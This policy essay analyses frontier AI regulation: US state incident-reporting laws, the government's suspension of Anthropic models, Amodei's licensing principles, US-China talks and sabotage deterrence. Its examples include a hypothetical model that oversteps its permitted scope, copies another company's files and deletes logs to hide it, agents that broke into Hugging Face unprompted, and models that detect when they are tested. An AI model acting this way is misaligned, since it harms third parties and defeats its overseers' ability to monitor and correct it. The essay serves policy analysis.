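Suppose a large developer operates in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 7 February 2028, it finds that a model in an internal test has gone beyond its permitted scope and copied files from another company's server. It has to report this quickly only if it is a "critical safety incident", which the three states define in almost identical words as any of the following:

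- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage
- a loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

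None of the three states requires an incident report if nobody was hurt and the model hid nothing. The developer must still follow its framework and avoid misleading statements about the risk. If it assessed the catastrophic risk from using the model internally, it must also send a summary of that assessment to an agency in each state, normally every three months.

Now suppose the model deleted its logs to hide the copying, and the developer concludes that this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must report this to New York's Department of Financial Services, and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general, by 9 a.m. on Thursday 10 February. It must report to California's Office of Emergency Services by Tuesday 22 February. SB 813 and AB 1405 impose no duties on the developer because they regulate auditors.

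In New York and Illinois, the reporting period begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion. In California, the period begins when the developer discovers the incident. But a developer that misreads the evidence, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face, may not report in time under any of these laws.

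All three states give developers 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But if a model openly entered a hospital's network and was about to switch off equipment, the laws, read literally, might not count this as a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt. Most developers would presumably call the police anyway, but the deadline should not depend on whether the model was deceptive.

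SB 1047's broader definition covered a model's autonomous behavior that a user had not requested, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Even the version without deception might therefore have required a report within 72 hours.

Employees could report some of what the developer did not. California and Illinois protect employees who warn the attorney general of a specific and substantial danger, but only if their job is to manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another department would have to rely on general whistleblower law. The Illinois auditor might examine the test months later. Neither a report nor an audit would require the developer to end the test on Monday morning.

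### The dispute over pre-emption

Pre-emption means that federal law or policy overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. Hochul signed RAISE eight days later. IAPP describes it as the first major state AI legislation to pass despite the order.

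An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Department of Justice would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with an act of Congress, and there is no federal law on frontier AI for it to conflict with. The department could argue that these state laws place an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raise almost all the pork that Californians eat.

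Companies might do better with a free-speech argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably could not require social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A duty to describe safety procedures is less controversial, but a developer could claim that it is also compelled speech. As of December 2026, no court is known to have blocked any of the three frontier laws. SB 53 is in force, and RAISE and SB 315 are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

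Opponents of state regulation say it burdens companies with a patchwork of rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also calls the growing set of state laws a patchwork. Developers already have different reporting deadlines in different states, and New York's regulators can add requirements. If all 50 states chose their own thresholds and tests, a company might spend more effort on paperwork than on safety. Another objection is that California's legislature in effect sets rules for an industry that serves the whole country, although most Americans cannot vote for its members.

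The patchwork of state laws is still small. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three states share one core template, including its definitions and thresholds. A developer could send the same incident report to all three within 72 hours, at trivial cost for a company with revenue above $500 million. To avoid duplication, each state also lets companies meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that it recognises as at least equivalent. California and Illinois stop their own cities from making rules of this kind, so they accept the argument against a patchwork within their borders.

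Supporters reply that the federal government is not legislating. Newsom justified SB 53 partly by the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Springfield Business Journal reports that Illinois' governor, JB Pritzker, said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but were unwilling. In his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called Washington "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks.

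Supporters of the state laws have the better argument as long as Congress does nothing. A federal minimum standard could remove most of the inconsistency between states, but pre-emption without one would remove three modest laws and put nothing in their place. Their argument would weaken if states adopted rules that directly conflicted, for example if one state required a developer to publish information that another required it to keep secret.

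### What the industry's support shows

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. This could mean that the rules are workable, or that they are too weak to matter.

There is good evidence that these state laws are weak. California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly requires what they were already doing. California dropped the provisions that would have restricted developers most, and New York cut its penalties. A $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, while the European Union could fine the same company $600 million.

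But some of the industry fought even these rules. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* describes heavy resistance from technology companies and other businesses to comprehensive state AI laws. In late 2025 a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began a campaign against Alex Bores, who sponsored RAISE in the State Assembly and was running for Congress. The spending suggests that opponents expected the law to burden them, although they may have feared that it would lead to stricter ones.

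The Illinois law gives some support to that fear, because it took a template that companies had come to accept and added an audit that California and New York had left out. The industry's support shows that publishing plans and reporting incidents are practical. It is little evidence of whether companies would accept a regulator who could delay a profitable model, because none of these laws creates one.

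### More notice, but no power to stop

These laws are most effective at informing officials about risks. They explicitly cover models that a developer uses only internally, whereas it is disputed whether the European Act does. Officials will receive regular summaries of the risks from internal use, from companies that might otherwise have told them nothing. However, the definition of a critical incident is too narrow, and the reports are exempt from public-records laws. The public will see only anonymised annual summaries, which California must begin publishing in January 2027.

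These five laws fail the stop test because they don't let any state official hold back a release or end an experiment on the grounds that a model is dangerous. An attorney general can seek a fine after a developer breaks its framework, and might use other consumer law to ask a judge for an order.

The state laws reach American developers well but most foreign developers poorly. SB 53 does not exempt foreign companies, but fines are as hard to collect abroad as damages. California's compute threshold could become outdated, like the European one. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

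The states legislated quickly. California's SB 53 took effect 15 months after the veto of SB 1047, much less time than the European Union needed for its AI Act. Yearly audits could still fall behind AI development. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every three months, it would grow 16-fold between audits, and an auditor could spend much of the time examining controls built for obsolete models.

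The laws are strong on restraint because the main penalties require an elected attorney general to sue and a court to rule. Secrecy weakens that restraint somewhat, since voters might never find out if an agency received an alarming report and did nothing.

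## Federal regulation in the United States

One act of Congress could bind most of the world's frontier developers, because most of them are American. Congress has not passed such a law, so the executive branch has relied on powers it already had. On 2 June 2026 President Trump offered developers a voluntary review of their new models. Ten days later, his Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

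### The voluntary review

Trump made the offer in Executive Order 14409. Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies
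- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- help the government choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early

All of this is voluntary. Section 3(c) rules out using that part of the order to create a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit. Developers can ignore the review without breaking the law, and officials gain no new power to stop a model they find alarming. Trump had refused to sign an earlier draft in May. According to PBS, he said that America was leading China and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead".

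The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thinks the order matters anyway, because it sets up classified benchmarks and a review period before release. Congress could later make the same process compulsory. It would then have to fix some problems that another firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), identifies: the government has no deadline for answering developers, may tell them little about how their models scored, and gives them little opportunity to challenge a designation.

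The review also misses much of the risk from superintelligence. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could design a pathogen or automate AI research might not qualify for review. The review happens shortly before release, which is too late to prevent an attack during testing, like the one on Hugging Face. The order prioritizes prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but this does not address agents that break in without being told to.

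### How the government switched off Claude Fable 5

American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States. The Commerce Department applied this rule to Anthropic on 12 June, in a letter received at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own employees. Fable 5 was the public model, and Mythos 5 was the more capable cybersecurity system underneath it. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for all customers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says they were off worldwide by midnight.

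The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. DW reports that officials had found potential vulnerabilities that could let people misuse the models. In late June the department let a few American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic made several promises, including that it would proactively detect and deal with security risks. Fable 5 returned the next day.

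Few checks applied during those 18 days. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it, according to S&P Global (2026). The department can impose such controls by private letter, and has often done so to stop chip sales to China. Just Security, a legal website, noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. The public learned of the order because Anthropic announced it the same day.

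Anthropic would have found the order hard to challenge in court. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog identifies some weak points in the government's position. One rule that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from a few countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The department also cited a broader power to set interim controls on emerging technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the legal authority "plausible" but the facts "murky".

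Because the government never published its reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the suspension prevented an attack or needlessly took a useful product from customers. The libertarian Cato Institute said the episode strengthened the case for Congress to legislate. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute to set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

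Export controls are also poorly suited to preventing a loss of control. The order did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using the two models, so an American team could have kept using Fable 5 to build its successor. Anthropic could withdraw the models only because customers used them over the internet and never held a copy. R Street argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

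### Amodei's five principles

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would give officials a power to block models openly. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describe its five principles:

1. Risk assessment: a developer would assess an advanced model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
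2. Testing: a government agency or a licensed private body would test the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. A speed limit: a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors.
5. Pacing: if a model's capabilities passed a set limit without a matching improvement in safeguards, the government could block its training or use.

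Amodei's proposal in June would have let the government block only the release of a model. The November version also covers training and internal use, which is where the attack on Hugging Face began. He wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Companies that followed them would still be liable for any harm they caused.

Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose, as a simplification, that a developer needs 120 days to build a new model, and that each new model doubles the speed of the developer's research. With no wait, it would finish new models on days 120, 180, 210 and 225. With a 90-day wait, it could not use the first new model until day 210. By then it would have done three-quarters of the work on the second model at the old speed. It would finish the rest at double speed by day 225, when it would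 have two new models instead of four.

A 90-day wait would let a model help build its successor at most about four times a year, however fast research became. But it would not limit how much each model improves on the last. A single large step could produce a superintelligence, and the wait would begin only after it existed. The fifth principle is meant to cover this case, but it needs agreed measures of both capabilities and safeguards. Pachocki has admitted how hard it is to compare capabilities between laboratories, and safeguards are probably harder to measure.

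A federal statute would at least cover companies that have not chosen to delay releases. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

### Licences in aviation, medicine and banking

Amodei based his June proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. His later principles also resemble the rules for medicines and banks.

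| | Aviation | Medicines | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What needs permission** | Test flights of a prototype, then the finished design | Trials in people, then sale | Taking deposits |
| **Who does the checking** | The FAA, which delegates much of the work to manufacturers' staff | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), using the company's trial data | Government supervisors, some of whom work inside the largest banks |
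| **How long it takes** | Five to nine years for a new type of aircraft | Typically seven to eight years | It continues for as long as the bank exists |
| **What happens if the regulator finds a danger** | It can ground the aircraft | It can stop the trial or withdraw the drug | It can restrict the bank or close it |
| **Closest part of Amodei's plan** | Testing with a power to block | Risk assessment before internal use | Embedded evaluators and pacing |

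Precedents in aviation and medicine support his decision to cover models before release. A drug company must send its plans to the FDA and wait 30 days before first giving a new drug to people, and the agency can forbid the trial during that time. Trump's executive order also allows 30 days for a review, but the reviewing officials cannot forbid anything.

The timetables are much harder to copy. A frontier model that had to wait seven years for approval would be obsolete long before anyone could use it. An AI regulator would have to finish its review in weeks, or start it during training, and the review would probably be less thorough.

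AI tests are also harder to interpret than drug trials. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, researchers can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people. Similarly, about 3 million test runs without an escape attempt would give them 95% confidence that a model tries to escape in fewer than about 1 in a million runs. Computers can do that many runs, so in this respect AI is easier to test than a drug. But the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way after the test as during it, which is a less safe assumption for AI than for drugs because models have sometimes detected that they were being tested.

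Banking offers the best precedent for tying capabilities to safeguards. International rules require a bank to fund at least 4.5% of its assets, weighted by risk, with its shareholders' money. A bank whose risk-weighted assets double from $100 billion to $200 billion must therefore have at least $9 billion of shareholders' money, up from $4.5 billion. Nobody has an equivalent unit for AI safeguards, so a regulator could not say how much more protection a model needs when it becomes twice as capable.

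Supervisors with good access can also fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. The government protected the depositors' money afterwards, but no fund could reverse a permanent loss of control over a superintelligence.

### Objections to the plan

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei's plan would lead to regulatory capture. Freedom Bunker reports his argument that large developers, which can afford many lawyers, would write the rules and use them to shut out everyone else. He also objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also notes that Amodei is asking the government to impose "his own proposed regulations"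 on every frontier company.

A company such as Argil would presumably be exempt, because the rules are for frontier models. According to Terry, the proposals have also been poorly received outside Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they favor the whole industry. But they could still protect the current leaders from a new company trying to catch up.

Le Pogam's point about officials is stronger, but Amodei has considered it. His June proposal would limit the blocking power to four named risks and protect companies against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Fable 5 case shows why such protections matter. It also shows that officials can already stop a model without explaining why, so they have that power even if no law is passed.

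Amodei acknowledges that even honest regulators might do the job badly. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that officials often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits, and accepts that regulation is therefore "often both ineffective and burdensome". Embedded evaluators would give officials better information, and private testers could supply expertise that the government lacks. Neither would guarantee good judgement, and no country has yet run a regulator of this kind.

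The most common political objection to federal regulation is that America would lose ground to China. Amodei replies that the government should protect the American lead by other means, which would give companies room to be careful. He wants it to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and act against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model.

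The faster models improve, the more of the lead over China the 60-to-90-day wait would use up. Suppose a company finishes three frontier models a year. If each makes research 20% faster, the company loses 36 to 54 days of research a year to the wait, and a six-month lead would last more than three years. If each doubles the speed of research, the company loses 180 to 270 days a year, and the lead would be gone within about a year. But people most need the time to check new models when AI is improving this fast.

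America's lead over China may be less secure than it looks. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks China may already be stealing the weights of American models. If so, going faster would not preserve that lead, and Congress could require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models.

Representative Greg Casar objects from the other side that the plan would still permit superintelligence. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", he wrote on the day the essay appeared. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build superintelligence first. The fifth principle could forbid superintelligence for years if regulators set and enforced strict limits. But it would let a developer proceed once regulators judged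 its safeguards adequate, and Casar has good reason to doubt that anybody could make that judgement about a system more capable than its examiners.

### Public opinion and the new Congress

Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. The numbers match a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025. Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed, with a sampling error of about two percentage points. But the question combined AI safety with data security, so someone who worried only about stolen medical records would also have chosen the rules.

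The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Most respondents had probably not thought much about the subject, so advertising or a new incident could change their answers. Wiblin also reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. None of these polls measured how much people would give up for safety, or whether the issue would change their vote.

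In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. They received 56% of the House vote to Republicans' 42%, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* mentions discontent over the cost of living and the war against Iran. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash. The result gives Congress an opportunity to regulate AI, but not a clear mandate.

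By 3 December, Democrats had 260 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Two House seats in Louisiana depended on runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans were favoured in both. The table assumes that Republicans win both and that every member votes.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| Overcome a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 of 44 |
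| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 30 of 175 |

Supporters of AI legislation could probably win the votes of four Republican senators, since several Republicans in the Senate, including Josh Hawley, have pushed for action. Overriding a veto would be much harder. Before the election Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026), though he later suggested that he might cooperate on health care. Wiblin doubts that Congress has the votes to override him on a strong AI bill, and thinks getting them would take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack.

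Congress has some ways around a veto. It could add AI provisions to a bill that the president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin suggests using such a bill to fund the federal AI centre that he expects to become the regulator. The Senate can reject nominees for important posts, and committees can make executives testify under oath about which models their companies are training and what their safety tests found. These steps would mostly keep the government better informed, and none would let it block a model.

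The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, now before Congress, would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025. Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft from June that would create a federal framework and temporarily pre-empt some state laws. Bills not enacted by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill. Such a bill will compete for time with their 100-day agenda on living costs and oversight of the administration.

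Voters have therefore been able to replace the Congress that did not act, but the president can block legislation from the new Congress until his term ends in January 2029. Over that Congress's two-year term, AI task horizons could grow from eightfold, if they double every eight months, to 256-fold, if they double every three.

### Existing powers and the proposed law

| Test | Federal powers as used in 2026 | Amodei's plan, if Congress passed it |
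|---|---|---|
| Notice | Weak, because the review is voluntary and measures only hacking | Good, because evaluators would see models during training |
| Stop | Strong against sales, weak against internal use | Strong, if officials can recognise a dangerous model and are willing to block it |
| Reach | Good for American developers, poor for foreign ones | Much the same, though tighter chip controls would slow Chinese developers |
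| Pace | Hours, in the Fable 5 case | Fast once in force, but it may take years to pass |
| Restraint | Poor, because the government acted in private and gave no detailed reason | Better, if the law requires published reasons and allows appeals |

Speed and restraint conflict less than the Fable 5 case might suggest. A statute could let officials suspend a model the same evening, then require them to give written reasons within a week and end the suspension after a month unless a court extended it. Officials could keep some evidence secret by showing it only to the judge. Under such a statute, they could still have acted on that Friday in June, but they would have had to explain why by the following Friday.

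## International coordination short of a ban

Even the strictest American law would not bind a developer in China, and American politicians are reluctant to slow their own companies while Chinese ones carry on. Governments have handled other dangers that cross borders by exchanging promises, agreeing on standards and threatening one another, often without banning the technology involved.

### What the United States and China have agreed

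In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement required little of either country, since neither is known to have wanted AI to make that decision, and neither can check that the other is keeping its word. Officials from the two countries had met in Geneva that May to discuss AI, but regular talks did not follow.

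Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry then confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The governments held the first session in September as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would hold another session by November and set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

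Some people compare the channel to the Cold War hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, but they did not agree until 1971 on which nuclear accidents to report to each other. A channel for AI has a further problem, because a government can report only what it knows. OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. If those agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, the hospital might have found them before the White House had anything to report. Beijing could have used a hotline to ask whether an American company had made a mistake or the United States had attacked, but it would still have had to decide whether to believe the answer.

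The two governments also want different things from the talks. A Chinese spokesman said on 28 September that China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for talks on rules that would apply worldwide (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He would apparently accept a deal between two presidents but not one that gives an international body authority over American companies.

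The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety risks and said AI must always stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump announced the next day that they would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. He also said that "whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins". Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted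 in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its lead.

The most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting concerns weapons. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Bessent also described it in two ways, first saying that humans should be involved in any military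 decision that AI makes, and elsewhere that no major operation should begin without a human. Under the second, narrower version, a general could approve a campaign once and let AI choose every target. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

China's domestic AI rules deal mostly with content that reaches the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep banned content out of its output, and services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment. The rules exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they don't cover the internal models that matter most for loss of control. A national framework on AI safety, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and biological weapons, but it is guidance, not law. Chinese officials could probably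 do more than the written rules suggest. In November 2020 they halted the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. They could presumably stop an AI project just as quickly, but the company would have little chance of contesting the order.

### Summits, shared tests and red lines

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Governments have struggled to go further at later summits, and in Paris in February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. The next summit is due in Geneva in June 2027.

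Shared testing has produced more practical results. In late 2024 the American and British government testers jointly examined one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI before release. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed a network of government testing institutes to develop common methods, but China was not among the founders. Common tests would let each government judge other countries' models by a standard it trusts. But a rival could learn from a good test of whether a model can design a pathogen what such a model needs to know. Safeguards are easier to share. In 1962 an American official publicly described the electronic locks on his country's nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to fit its own.

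A red line is narrower than a ban on superintelligence because it forbids one use or behaviour and leaves the rest of the technology legal. In September 2025 more than 200 politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on a set of red lines by the end of 2026. They suggested possible lines, such as prohibiting AI systems that replicate on their own and AI control of nuclear weapons, but did not choose the set themselves. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

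Red lines work best for deliberate acts. A government that promises not to use AI to design biological weapons knows what it must not do. But OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, so they would have violated a rule against AI systems hacking third parties without anyone deciding to violate it. To prevent such cases, states would have to agree on the precautions developers must take, which brings back all the difficulties of regulation.

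More than 30 political leaders have endorsed an international agency to write and enforce these standards, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). In July 2025, China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and offered to host it in Shanghai. Two months later, the White House's science adviser told the United Nations that America rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. An agency without American support could still publish research and compare incident reports, but it could not inspect the companies that matter most.

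### A club of middle-sized countries

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose a plan that does not depend on the United States or China. As PYMNTS summarises it, countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union would admit an AI company to their markets only if it accepted independent audits and testing before release. They would also share laboratories and a system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want these countries to agree on a common agenda in time for the Geneva summit.

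These countries have about 2.3 billion people and a combined economy about as large as America's. If a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earned two-fifths of it there, leaving would cost it $8 billion a year. If it earned a fifth of its revenue in the European Union, leaving only that market would cost it $4 billion a year. A common test would also be cheaper for the company than half a dozen national ones.

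The plan has the same gap as the European Act, since a company can obey every condition of sale and still run a dangerous model internally. Members would also be tempted to cheat. If a new model could find flaws in a country's power grid, a country that allowed it in before the audit was finished would be safer than its neighbours while they waited. The United States could offer early access, or threaten tariffs, to break up the group.

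Some of these countries have stronger leverage through the supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Withholding these products would affect models that nobody sells as well as those on the market. But it would also hurt the companies and anger the United States, which protects both countries, so the Netherlands and South Korea seem very unlikely to do it over a failed audit.

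### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states may restrain one another without any agreement. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate China. If it loses control, China suffers along with everyone else. China therefore has a strong reason to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with missile strikes on data centres. The United States has the same reason to sabotage a Chinese project. If both governments understand this, neither should try to race ahead.

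Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the relationship between the great powers. They suggest making it more stable by building data centres far from cities and telling rivals which acts would provoke which response. The idea is attractive because it applies to developers in both countries and doesn't require either government to trust the other. But it assumes each side can see what the other is doing, can act in time, and can attack without starting a war.

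Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a satellite can see a missile launch, but AI is much harder to measure. They add that existing measures are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised a similar objection in a 2025 essay arguing that mutual sabotage probably won't work. METR's experience supports them, since even with access to Anthropic's internal data it could only roughly estimate how much progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would normally have less information. It would easily notice a huge data centre, and spies might learn a company's plans, but neither would reliably show how close the company was to superintelligence.

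Sabotage is most useful early, when a government has the least reason to risk it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China would lose 100 if an American project succeeded in dominating it and 500 in a nuclear war, and that sabotage would work half the time. If China thinks the project has a 2% chance of leading to domination, sabotage is worth 0.5 × 0.02 × 100 = 1, so China should try it only if the chance of starting a war is below 0.2%. If China thinks the chance of domination is 50%, sabotage is worth 25, and China should accept up to a 5% chance of war. But by the time domination looks that likely, the American system might be good enough to defend itself, or the developer might have copied it elsewhere. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting work on superintelligence, has argued that the states would need a clearer and earlier trigger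 than the point at which AI takes over AI research.

Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them within months and later installed many more. An AI developer that lost a data centre would still have its staff and methods, and probably a copy of its best model.

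**Escalation.** Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely but also weakens the threat meant to deter the race. But if a rival's AI were obviously improving itself rapidly, a government might risk nuclear war rather than accept defeat, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Better visibility into a rival's progress would therefore make the threat of sabotage more credible but could also make war more likely. Taiwan adds to the risk of war because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

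The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear arsenal. If he is right, a country that falls behind in AI can still defend itself and has much less reason to attack. Others think espionage would quickly erase any lead. But Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

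Deterrence is also aimed at governments that want to dominate others, but a loss of control can happen without such a government. A company that thinks it is building a better coding assistant would not expect anyone to bomb it, and its own government might not know that the company needed restraining. At best, the threat of sabotage gives the United States and China a reason to negotiate. Rendall and colleagues think negotiation is still possible because China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it into a race.

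### How three treaties dealt with cheating

No legislature can penalise two countries for racing each other, so a treaty between them lasts only if cheating is easy to detect or does the cheater more harm than good.

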